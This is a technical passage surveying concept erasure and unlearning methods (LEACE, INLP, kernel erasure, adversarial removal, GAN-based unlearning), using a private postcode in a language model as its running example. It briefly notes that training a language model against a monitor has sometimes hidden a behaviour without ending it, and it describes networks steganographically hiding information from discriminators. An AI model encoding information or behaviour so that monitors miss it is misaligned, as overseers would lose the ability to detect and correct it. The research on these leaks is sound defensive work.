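where m₁ and m₀ are the mean representations of forbidden and benign texts. If the means differ, the gradient isn't zero, and a small step in the direction m₁ − m₀ lowers the loss. The concept is then not guarded. The same line shows that equal means and zero covariance are one condition, since π(1 − π) is positive.

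The proof is about losses, and a linear classifier can still be more accurate than chance. Suppose the representation is a single number. Forbidden texts produce −1 two thirds of the time and +2 otherwise, while benign texts produce +1 two thirds of the time and −2 otherwise. Both groups average zero, so the label is linearly guarded. Yet the rule "forbidden if negative" is right two thirds of the time. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero, but someone who tried every threshold would. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn of the same weakness when a few outliers pull a group's mean away from most of its members. They also propose projecting along the difference between two multidimensional medians. This method has a guarantee about misclassifications, but computing it exactly is impractical for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

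### LEACE: whiten, project, unwhiten

The theorem turns erasure into a problem in linear algebra. If an edit replaces x with Px + b, the new covariance with the label is P times the old one. With s for the old covariance, the edit guards the concept exactly when Ps = 0. Many matrices satisfy this, including P = 0, which erases everything. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new:

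r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − m)

Here m is the overall mean. W is the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of the representation's covariance matrix. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the direction Ws. (When some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse.)

In the two-number example, the covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and s = (1, 0). For the text with representation (2, 2), the steps are:

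1. Whiten. Multiplying by W gives (1.155, 1.155). Over all texts, the whitened coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
2. Project. Whitening also turns s into (0.789, −0.211), and removing this direction from the text's whitened representation leaves (0.366, 1.366).
3. Unwhiten. Multiplying by W⁻¹ gives (1, 2).

The same steps in symbols give r(x) = (x₂/2, x₂) for every text. LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear prediction from x₂, which is x₂/2 because the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is 1, half the variance of x₂. Both new coordinates are uncorrelated with the label because x₂ is.

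The mean squared change is the average of (x₁ − x₂/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For the orthogonal projection to (0, x₂), it is 2. The projection moves each point to the nearest point on the line where x₁ = 0, but guardedness doesn't require the results to lie on that line. *LEACE* proves that its edit is also the smallest under other inner products.

Erasing a concept with k classes requires removing at most k − 1 directions, so guarding the label "forbidden" takes one. Guarding the identity of the postcode can take far more, because Britain has nearly two million postcodes. A representation with 4,096 numbers has only 4,096 independent directions. If the mean representations of different postcodes vary in all of them, the only edit of this form that guards the postcode replaces every representation with the same constant. Treating each of the postcode's seven characters as a separate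 concept would require removing at most about 250 directions, though a classifier might still predict combinations of characters.

LEACE removed one direction from BERT's representations of biographies, which reduced linear prediction of gender to chance. A profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap to 0.158 and accuracy to 78.1%. The edited representations therefore still contained information that led the classifier to treat women and men in the same profession differently.

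### The exclusive-or case

In the two-coordinate example from the previous section, the representation is one of the four points (±1, ±1), and the text is forbidden when the product x₁x₂ is +1 (the exclusive-or pattern). The representations of forbidden and benign texts both average (0, 0), so their covariance with the label is already zero. LEACE therefore returns every point unchanged, and the product still determines the label exactly.

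An ordinary network layer can also recover the label. A common type of neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. One such neuron computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), and another computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂). Their outputs add up to 2 for every forbidden text and 0 for every benign one, so the label is linearly readable again after this layer.

Even the softmax function at the end of a language model can reveal a guarded label. *LEACE* cites a 2023 result by Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell on log-linear guardedness, which is guardedness against classifiers that turn linear scores into probabilities. If such a classifier has several classes, its probabilities can leak the concept to a second classifier that uses them as input. For example, suppose the representation is a single number x that is 0 for benign texts and either +1 or −1, equally often, for forbidden ones, so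 that both groups average zero. A language model's last layer might give three possible next tokens the scores 2x, 0 and −2x. The second token then has a probability of 0.33 after a benign text and 0.12 after a forbidden one, so a threshold on that probability identifies the label.

### Scrubbing every layer

A single edit inside a deep network isn't enough, because a later layer can make the guarded concept readable again from a nonlinear trace like the exclusive-or pattern or, in a transformer, from the neighbouring words. *LEACE* therefore introduces concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE to the input of every transformer block. The procedure runs a sample of text through the first layer, fits and applies an edit there, then passes the edited representations to the next layer and does the same there. Fitting all the edits on the original model and applying them together could fail, because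 each edit changes the inputs of all later layers.

INLP would remove too much for this. In an experiment on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags such as "noun" and "verb", LEACE deleted 17 dimensions from a layer. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by guessing.

The scrubbing experiments removed part-of-speech information from seven language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They compared LEACE with SAL, a method that uses orthogonal projections, and with a control that removed the same number of random directions. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

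| Model | Unedited | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
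| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* takes the increase as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded parts of speech. I find that plausible, but the control is weak because it matches the number of directions removed and not how much the representations vary along them. Some of the damage may therefore come from the size of the edits. Three of the Pythia models ended up worse than the frequency baseline, which suggests that they lost more than grammar. Part of speech is also about as broad as a concept can be in a language model, and *LEACE* calls for tests on much narrower ones; a private person's postcode would be an example.

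LEACE's projection is oblique, meaning that it moves points at a slant, and this can take them farther from the origin. In the two-number example, it moves (0, 2) to (1, 2). When scrubbing applied the projection at many layers, the numbers sometimes grew until the model's output was undefined. Mixing in some of the orthogonal projection prevented this and kept the concept linearly guarded at every layer.

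### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

One way to handle the exclusive-or case is to add the product x₁x₂ to the representation as a third coordinate and then erase linearly. Kernel methods do this efficiently for very large sets of added features. A kernel is a function that gives the dot product of two vectors after the features have been added, so an algorithm that needs only dot products never has to compute the features themselves. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) plays the R-LACE game with several kernels, then trains a small network to map the result back to an ordinary vector.

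On word vectors, this often worked against a classifier that used the same kernel. The accuracy of gender prediction fell from over 99% to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels, but only to 75% for the Laplace kernel. It mostly failed against other classifiers. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender 98% of the time, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the erasure had used.

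A three-coordinate version of the exclusive-or pattern shows how this can happen. Let the representation be (±1, ±1, ±1), with all eight points equally likely, and let the text be forbidden when x₁x₂x₃ = +1. Every coordinate and every product of two different coordinates averages zero in both groups, so erasure with those features changes nothing. A classifier that can multiply all three coordinates still predicts the label perfectly. Adding triple products to the erasure would remove this pattern but not the equivalent one with four coordinates.

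Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the two groups' whole distributions instead of a chosen set of features. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the following quantity, the squared maximum mean discrepancy, as small as possible:

average k(x, x′) within the forbidden group + average k(x, x′) within the benign group − 2 × average k(x, x′) across the groups

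Here k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For the true distributions, this quantity is zero only when both groups have the same distribution. In the exclusive-or case, LEOPARD could keep x₁ and discard x₂, because x₁ alone is +1 or −1 equally often in both groups. That removes the label completely but also loses half the representation.

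The loss of useful information is also large on real data. Saillenfest and Lemberger applied LEACE and then LEOPARD to BERT's representations of biographies, keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions. Nonlinear classifiers trained afterwards predicted gender with 55.9% accuracy, compared with 99.4% before and 53.5% for guessing. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. When only 50 dimensions were kept, accuracy fell to 54.1% for both gender and profession. These results are much stronger than those from kernel erasure, but they come from only one type of classifier, a multilayer perceptron, and a finite sample can't establish that two distributions are identical.

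*LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier while preserving the rest of the representation, unless we know in detail how the data was generated. This is because a representation could in principle hold the concept in encrypted form, which is also the idea behind Chen and colleagues' work on undetectable distributions.

### Leakage within groups

Even if a company achieved perfect erasure, making the whole representation statistically independent of the label, someone who knew a little more about the text might still recover the label.

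Suppose half of all prompts ask for an address and half don't, and that 80% of the address prompts are forbidden but only 20% of the others are. If the representation depended only on the kind of prompt, its distribution over forbidden prompts would be a mixture of 80% address prompts and 20% others, and its distribution over benign prompts would be the reverse. These mixtures match only if the representation reveals nothing about the kind of prompt. A representation that is independent of the forbidden-or-benign label but still helps recognise address prompts must therefore depend on the label within at least one kind of prompt. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this holds whenever the task and the concept are associated. They also show that leakage can occur without an association. If the representation is the exclusive-or of two independent coin flips,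 it reveals nothing about either flip by itself, but anyone who has the representation and knows one flip can work out the other.

They prove a similar result for linear guardedness. The covariance between the representation and the label is the sum of a part within the task groups and a part due to differences between them. Global erasure makes this sum zero. If the task is still linearly readable and associated with the label, the between-group part isn't zero, so the within-group part can't be zero either.

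Continuing the example, let the representation be a single number that averages +1 for address prompts and −1 for the others. For forbidden and benign texts to have equal means overall, the four groups could have these averages:

| | Forbidden | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Address prompts | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Other prompts | −2.5 | −0.625 |

Forbidden texts average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, and benign texts also average 0. But anyone who writes the prompt knows which kind it is, and among the address prompts, benign texts average 1.875 higher than forbidden ones, a difference nearly as large as the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

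Ravfogel and colleagues had already noticed in *Null It Out* that a dataset could be guarded for gender as a whole while gender was still predictable among the nurses in it. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

He and colleagues measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. In their scenario, the hospital wants to share image representations for diagnosing a collapsed lung without revealing which patients had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a linear classifier fitted and tested on the data used to compute the edit had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the tube. LEACE guarantees this result on that data, so it is not evidence of privacy. The edit also passed a second common check, because stronger attackers reached 0.804 on new images, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give.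 But among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUC fell only from 0.870 before erasure to 0.771, so most of the information about treatment beyond the diagnosis had survived.

Meanwhile, the AUC of linear classifiers for the diagnosis itself dropped from 0.907 to 0.731. He and colleagues therefore fit a variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis, which requires at most two directions. It restored the diagnostic AUC to 0.865 with almost the same leakage within groups, 0.767, but by giving up global guardedness, so the diagnosis can still give some information about the tube. On 85 pairs of attributes, most of them only weakly associated, in celebrity photographs, the variant's advantage over LEACE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On those photographs, ordinary LEACE left an average of at least 91.5% of the within-group leakage in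 each of the four image models tested.

Separating the task from the concept before erasing the concept can also reduce the damage to the task. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, report that adding this step before existing erasure methods raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage.

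### The weights stay in place

INLP, R-LACE and LEACE edit a network's activations. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues freeze a trained network, insert the projection before its last layer and retrain only that layer. Concept scrubbing inserts an edit at every transformer block and changes none of the original weights. Someone who has the scrubbed model's files can remove the edits and recover the original network, including the concept, without any training.

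This doesn't matter for the hospital, since it shares only the edited representations and keeps the X-rays and original representations to itself. A recipient who has only (x₂/2, x₂) can't calculate x₁, because many values of x₁ lead to the same result. A company that releases a language model is in a different position, because the model computes x₁ again from each prompt.

The company could make the edits harder to remove by merging each one into the weights of the next layer. In the two-number example, a neuron that computes ax₁ + bx₂ would become one that computes (a/2 + b)x₂. This leaves no separate projection to delete, and nobody can recover a from the merged weight. But the earlier layers still compute x₁, so further training would only have to restore this neuron's connection to x₁, not teach the network to compute x₁ from text.

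Erasure could also affect the earlier weights if it were part of training. *LEACE* suggests building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, so that the network learns with the edits in place. It leaves open whether gradient descent would then learn to encode the concept in a purely nonlinear form, which the edits wouldn't remove.

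## Experiments in which the discriminator failed and the information remained

Experiments from 2016 to 2022 show that gradient descent can find an encoding that a trained discriminator misses. They are of historical interest, because the networks were small and nobody was trying to remove a fact from a chatbot. Most of the studies tried to hide a person's gender, race or identity, so they apply to the postcode only by analogy. The problem also occurs in larger networks, where training a language model against a monitor has sometimes hidden a behaviour from the monitor without ending it.

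### A message that only one network can decode

Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three networks together. Alice receives a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key, and outputs a ciphertext of 16 numbers. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key, and estimates the message. Eve also estimates the message, but receives only the ciphertext. This makes Eve a content decoder, a more demanding opponent than a discriminator that predicts one label.

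Eve's loss is the number of bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob share a different loss:

Bob's error + (8 − Eve's error)² / 8²

The last term is lowest when Eve gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong, as expected from guessing, so Alice and Bob gain nothing by making Eve do worse than chance. Training alternates between one update for Alice and Bob and two for Eve.

In 14 of 20 runs, Bob's error fell below 0.05 bits while Eve's rose above 7.3. Abadi and Andersen then froze Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair. The new Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, 6.1 on average. An error of 4.67 bits means the ciphertext reveals at least 2 bits about the message, whereas an error of 7.3 bits shows only that it reveals at least 0.09. The ciphertext was therefore much less safe than the original Eve's error suggested. Even so, most of the message remained hidden from every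 Eve, while Bob could decode nearly all of it.

They also tried public-key encryption, in which only Bob has the secret key and everyone receives a public key computed from it. In most runs where Eve seemed to have failed, a new Eve decoded the messages nearly as well as Bob, but in one run none of the five new Eves could.

In an unlearned model, the discriminator would correspond to Eve and the later layers to Bob. The key's counterpart is less obvious. Abadi and Andersen drew a new key for every message, so Eve couldn't learn it. A fixed key stored in the later layers' weights would protect the content less well, because a new discriminator could learn the same decoding from examples. The rest of the prompt is a better candidate, because the later layers can use it and a discriminator that receives one token at a time can't.

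### A photograph hidden in a map

Nobody asked for encryption in the system that Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) examined in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. CycleGAN translates between two kinds of image, in this case aerial photographs and street maps. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map, and another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two discriminators compare the generated images with real ones. Since the training set doesn't pair photographs with their maps, a further loss term checks that each image survives the round trip:

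‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

G restored the colours of roofs and the positions of trees from the generated street map, although a street map doesn't normally record either. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed plain grey there, but G restored every dot.

When Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the generated maps, they found a fine pattern in areas that had looked blank. JPEG compression ruined the reconstruction, and so did random noise of only about 3 brightness levels out of 256. Smoother noise, which varied little between neighbouring pixels, had much less effect, because F had stored most of the photograph in tiny differences between adjacent pixels. In another test, they edited a tree into a field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G's output contained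 both trees.

Real maps don't contain this pattern, so an ideal discriminator would have detected it. The pattern survived because the actual discriminators were limited. It was also fragile, so a simple defence might be to add noise to the discriminator's input and pass the same noisy version to the later layers. But if the noise were present throughout training, the networks might learn a code that withstands it.

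### When a retain loss rewards keeping the content

Both systems had a loss term that could only be low if the content remained. Without Bob's error in the loss, Alice could defeat Eve by always producing the same ciphertext. Without the round-trip loss, training would not push F to record the dots on a roof.

In unlearning, the retain loss can have the same effect, depending on what is in it. If the retain set includes the scanned parish newsletter, the loss directly rewards predicting the woman's postcode. If it includes her neighbours' addresses, the loss rewards features that narrow her postcode down to a few streets. A loss that keeps the edited model's representations close to the original's on prompts about her would reward keeping whatever those representations contain. A retain set of soup recipes rewards neither keeping the postcode nor deleting it, but the postcode is already in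 the weights when unlearning begins.

A training loss meant to remove content can also reward keeping it, which can be easy to overlook. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested a method that hides an attribute by limiting the information in the representation. One part of its loss rewards a decoder for reconstructing the whole input from the representation and the attribute, which is supplied separately so that the representation needn't contain it. On three datasets, increasing the weight on hiding the attribute stopped the network from learning its main task but didn't make the attribute harder to predict. The same weight also multiplied the reconstruction term, which came to dominate the loss and kept information about the input in the representation.

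An ordinary task loss can favour keeping a concept the task doesn't need. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this for a simple network in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. A linear layer combines features that encode a person's profession with features that encode gender, then passes the result to a profession classifier and a gender adversary. If gender matches profession in the cases that are hardest to classify, some combination that includes gender gives the adversary the same accuracy as the gender-free combination. It also gives the profession classifier a wider margin, meaning the nearest example lies farther from the decision boundary.

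An example with eight texts shows how. The sign of m gives the profession, and the sign of p gives the gender.

| Number of texts | m | p | m alone | m + p/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −3 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | −3 | 1 | −3 | −2.5 |

The sign of m alone gives the right profession every time, so the task doesn't need p. But m + p/2, which includes gender, does better on both parts of the training objective. The text nearest the boundary is 1.5 away (1.34 after rescaling the combination to the same length as m), compared with 1 under m alone. Under m alone, the two genders average −0.5 and +0.5, which gives a linear adversary a slight advantage over guessing. Under m + p/2, both average zero, so no linear adversary has a lower loss than guessing. Yet a lookup table would recover gender every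 time from m + p/2, because each value occurs with only one gender, compared with 75% of the time from m alone.

### Training a new classifier afterwards

The simplest way to check whether a fooled discriminator missed information is to freeze the model and train another discriminator on it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained a small recurrent network to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji. An adversary with one hidden layer, connected to the network through a gradient reversal layer, tried to predict the race of the tweet's author, which an earlier project had estimated from location and wording. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time and the emoji did not predict race.

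After 50 passes through the data, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. An attacker on a network trained without an adversary reached 64.5%, so the adversarial training had removed more than half of the advantage over guessing, rather than all of it as the adversary's score suggested. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new attacker reached 59.7%.

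These leaks are small on average. An accuracy of 56.0% implies at least 0.01 bits of information about race per tweet, and 59.7% implies at least 0.03. But a few texts can reveal much more than the average. The tweets that repeated attacks consistently classified correctly tended to contain rarer words than the tweets on which the attacks disagreed. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that rare words had received too few updates for the training to remove the information from them. If so, the same could happen with a private person's postcode, which is also rare in text.

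Both classifiers had the same architecture, so the attacker's size can't explain the difference between 49.0% and 56.0%. A likely reason is that the adversary had to learn from representations that changed at every step, while the attacker's stayed fixed. Elazar and Goldberg also tested whether the network had removed the attribute only from its representations of the tweets it was trained on, but attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3% on those tweets across four pairs of task and attribute.

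They then tried to strengthen the adversary. The table gives the new attacker's accuracy, where 50% is chance. The main task was predicting the tweet's emoji in the race experiments, and predicting whether the tweet mentioned another user in the gender and age experiments.

| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 hidden units | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
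| One adversary, 8,000 hidden units | 57.1% | 55.4% | 59.8% |
| One adversary, 1.5 times the weight | 57.4% | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

Using several adversaries reduced the leak most consistently, but with ten the network couldn't learn its main task. A larger adversary helped with gender but not race, and no setting stopped the leak completely.

Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment with unbalanced data, in which 80% of the tweets with one kind of emoji came from one racial group and 80% of those with the other kind came from the other group. The attacker, which they still trained and tested on balanced data, now reached 60.6% after adversarial training. This fits the idea that a related task rewards keeping the attribute. The evidence is weak because the leak without an adversary was also larger than with balanced data, at 73.5%, and adversarial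 training removed a similar share of it. Attackers did better here against models trained with larger adversaries, reaching between 63.8% and 69.4%.

### Whether the leak carries over to new data

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) examined whether the attackers had learned a sign of gender that would hold in other data or only a coincidence in one collection of tweets. The team, which included Elazar, repeated the gender and age experiments and then applied the trained attackers to other data.

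On tweets by new authors from the same collection, the attackers still beat chance after adversarial training, with accuracies of 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections of tweets, blogs, hotel reviews and social media posts, accuracy for gender was between 48.3% and 52.6%. For age it was close to 50% on reviews and social media, but 55.1% on blogs. Attackers trained on the ordinary network did no better on these other collections, where their accuracy for age was at most 51.0%, compared with 67.9% on the original collection. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers relied on patterns specific to one sample, which wouldn't bias the network's decisions about new people.

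This is a good reason to test attackers on new data, but it leaves much of the original finding intact. The 56.0% and 59.7% were for race, which the follow-up didn't include. The follow-up also tested whether an attacker trained on tweets works on blogs, and an attacker trained on blogs might have found more. Barrett and colleagues describe their results as separate from the claim that adversarial training can't always remove an attribute. A narrow pattern might be enough to recover the postcode, because a content decoder would have to generalise from known postcodes to the woman's only on the same kind of web page.

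In speech, the leak did carry over to new people. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) trained a speech recogniser against an adversary that had to identify which of 251 people was speaking. The adversary's accuracy fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, even after extra training with the recogniser frozen. They then tested whether a different observer could tell if two recordings came from the same person, using speakers who weren't among the 251. Its error rate, measured where false matches and false rejections are equally common, fell from 23.1% to 19.6%, so adversarial training had made new speakers slightly easier to recognise. They suggest that the adversary had seen too few speakers, or that learning to identify known speakers is poor preparation for comparing unknown ones.

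### Different attacks and other layers

Some methods remove only what their designers measure. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two ways of removing gender stereotypes from word vectors. Both relied on a single gender direction, roughly the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". After the edit, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "teacher". They trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words that had been strongly stereotyped before the edit and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original stereotype 88.9% of the time for one method and 96.5% for the other, compared with over 98% for unedited vectors. Neither method used a learned adversary. Gonen and Goldberg expected the same result for a version that did, but they didn't test it.

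Song and Shmatikov attacked networks that had trained against an adversary. Their basic attacker had the same architecture as that adversary. They also built a stronger attack, called de-censoring, for someone who has a separate set of labelled examples:

1. Train a fresh network on the labelled examples to predict the attribute.
2. Train a small translator to turn the censored representation of each example into the fresh network's representation of it.
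3. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the translated version.

The translator only makes the remaining information easier to use. The table gives each attacker's accuracy.

| Attribute (main task) | Guessing | No adversary | After adversarial training | With de-censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of a face (gender) | 1.4% | 33.7% | 30.2% | 40.4% |
| Race of a face (gender) | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
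| Type of scene (indoors or outdoors) | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| Author of a tweet (author's age) | 6.9% | 38.5% | 34.3% | 36.6% |

De-censoring was better at recovering identity from the censored network than the basic attack was from the uncensored one. This means the basic attack had missed some information, not that censoring had added any. A fair comparison would therefore use the stronger attack on both networks.

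In the dataset used for the race result, race and gender were almost unrelated, with an association of 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. Information about race was therefore of little use for the task, yet much of it remained in the network. A loss that rewards keeping the content makes hiding more likely, but information can also remain because training never removed it.

Song and Shmatikov found more of the forbidden information in the earlier layers. In one experiment, they applied the adversary to the last layer of a network that classified faces by gender. They then attached new layers to the third of its five layers and trained this new network to identify people from a small set of photographs. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same photographs. Applying the adversary to an early layer mostly prevented this gain, but at full strength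 it lowered accuracy on the original task by 20 to 45 points.

A discriminator also needs examples of what it must detect. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, the classifiers' representations still revealed the race of new faces with about 61% to 62% accuracy. Training against a discriminator couldn't have prevented this, because all the discriminator's training examples would have had the same label. Similarly, a company can't train a discriminator on forbidden material that it hasn't thought to collect.

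*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a classifier trained after adversarial training could still recover attributes. It gives a weak adversary and correlation between the attributes and the prediction target as possible reasons. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that nonlinear classifiers could partly recover protected attributes even after earlier methods had fine-tuned the whole language model. Their own method replaces the trained adversary with a kernel-based measure of statistical dependence, and they report that it protects gender against nonlinear attackers. To preserve useful information, its loss also rewards dependence on the original representation. This could favour keeping the attribute, so the balance between the terms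 matters.

### When the output and the representation disagree

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, measured how much information about race remained in a model's representation and output. They put two trainable layers on top of a frozen tweet encoder and trained them to predict sentiment from data in which sentiment and race were correlated. They then tested how well linear classifiers could predict race on balanced test data from either the last hidden layer or the model's score for each sentiment.

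| Method | Sentiment accuracy | Race from representation | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three varied adversaries | 74.5% | 84.5% | 61.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 66.6% | 66.2% |

Adversarial training made race much harder to predict from the output but hardly changed the representation, even though the representation was the adversary's input. INLP, which repeatedly projects out linear classifiers, removed far more information about race from the representation, but almost everything a linear classifier could still find there also reached the output. Adversarial training would therefore better suit a model used only through a chat window, while INLP would better suit one that people might download.

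The comparison favours INLP somewhat, because the attackers were linear and INLP is designed to defeat linear classifiers. Han and colleagues partly attribute the leak to the frozen encoder and recommend training it against the adversary too. Their adversaries also had a learning rate ten times lower than the main network's, so they may have learned too slowly to be useful.

The same gap makes it hard to judge from a probe whether a network relies on a concept. Kumar and colleagues point out that a network can represent a feature without using it. A probe can also succeed after the concept has been perfectly removed. If the concept and the task label agree 80% of the time, features that encode only the task will predict the concept with 80% accuracy. They therefore measured reliance by how much accuracy dropped on examples where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictory sentences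 without negation words like "no" or "never". In one experiment, a classifier that initially ignored negation words began to rely on them after being trained against a negation adversary.

If the goal is a fair hiring tool, a feature that never affects a decision, such as a postcode, may be harmless, but a decoder could still read it from a hidden layer.

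## Unlearning with a discriminator in image classifiers

Starting in 2021, researchers used the adversarial game to make image classifiers forget particular photographs. The discriminator is trained to distinguish these photographs, called the forget set, from similar images that the network never saw in training. The two groups differ because a network is usually more confident about its training images. If training removes this difference, membership inference fails.

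Some papers with similar titles involve GANs in other ways. In *Generative Adversarial Networks Unlearning*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2023) remove images from a GAN itself. In *Machine Unlearning using a Multi-GAN based Model*, Hatua, Nguyen and Sung (2024) use GANs only to produce synthetic images for fine-tuning a classifier.

### Copying the confidence of an unseen image

Chen, Huang and Wang (2021), in *Machine unlearning via GAN*, start with two copies of a trained classifier. They freeze one copy and give it unseen images. The other copy serves as the generator and receives the images to forget. Each copy outputs a list of probabilities, one for every class. The discriminator learns to tell which copy a list came from, and the generator learns to produce lists like the frozen copy's. An ordinary classification loss on a small part of the retain set keeps the generator accurate.

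Chen and colleagues sort each list of probabilities from highest to lowest before the discriminator receives it. Suppose a network with two classes gives an unseen image the probabilities (0.45, 0.55) and a forget image of the first class (0.91, 0.09). Without sorting, copying the unseen image's list could turn (0.91, 0.09) into (0.43, 0.57), which is less confident but also wrong. With sorting, (0.57, 0.43) matches just as well, and the network still gives the right answer. Chen and colleagues wanted this outcome because a good classifier gets most unseen images right. Their discriminator therefore pushes the network to change how confident it is, but not which class it chooses.

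On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a membership attack identified 83% of the forget set as training images before unlearning and 18% afterwards, the same rate as on a retrained control. But the original network had been deliberately overfitted, and got 98% of its training images right but only 31.9% of its test images. Overfitting makes training images unusually easy to recognise, so the discriminator had a much clearer signal than it would have with a well-trained network.

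### Membership attackers as discriminators

*Discriminative Adversarial Unlearning* (Sharma, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses a stronger discriminator, a small transformer that performs membership inference. For each image, it receives the network's class probabilities, the correct label, and a measure of how much the probabilities change when noise is added to the image. The network learns to keep the discriminator from distinguishing forget images from unseen ones, while a classification loss preserves its accuracy on the retain set.

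The attacker receives only the label and the network's outputs. Sharma and colleagues warn that training against it tends to change mainly the network's final layer, leaving differences between forget images and unseen ones in the earlier features. They add a loss term on the features themselves, which pairs forget images with unseen ones and pushes each feature's values for the two images to rise and fall together across the pairs. If the pairs are random, this is an odd target, because a retrained control's features for two unrelated photographs would be roughly uncorrelated. The term also made little difference. When the network had to forget a random 10% of CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes, such as birds and dogs), its error on the forgotten images was 3.0% without the term and 3.5% with it, compared with 5.8% for the control.

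The remaining gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where the edited network got 10.5% of the forgotten images wrong and the control got 24.8% wrong. A separate confidence-based attack classified 30.1% of the forgotten images as unseen for the edited network and 49.7% for the control. The edited network still classified these images much more accurately than it would have without training on them.

*Adversarial Machine Unlearning* (Di, Yu and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) addresses a different weakness, the discriminator that lags behind the model. Its discriminator, called an auditor, is a linear support vector machine that receives the network's losses or class probabilities on forget and test images. Di, Yu and colleagues fit a new auditor in every round. They also calculate how the best auditor would change if the network's outputs changed slightly, and include this in the network's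 update.

For example, suppose the auditor has only one parameter, a threshold t halfway between the average loss a on forget images and the average loss b on unseen ones. Then

2t − a − b = 0

If the network raises a by 0.1, the best threshold t rises by 0.05. An ordinary adversarial update treats t as fixed, whereas this method accounts for the shift. For a support vector machine, whose best parameters have no such simple formula, the implicit function theorem gives the corresponding shift.

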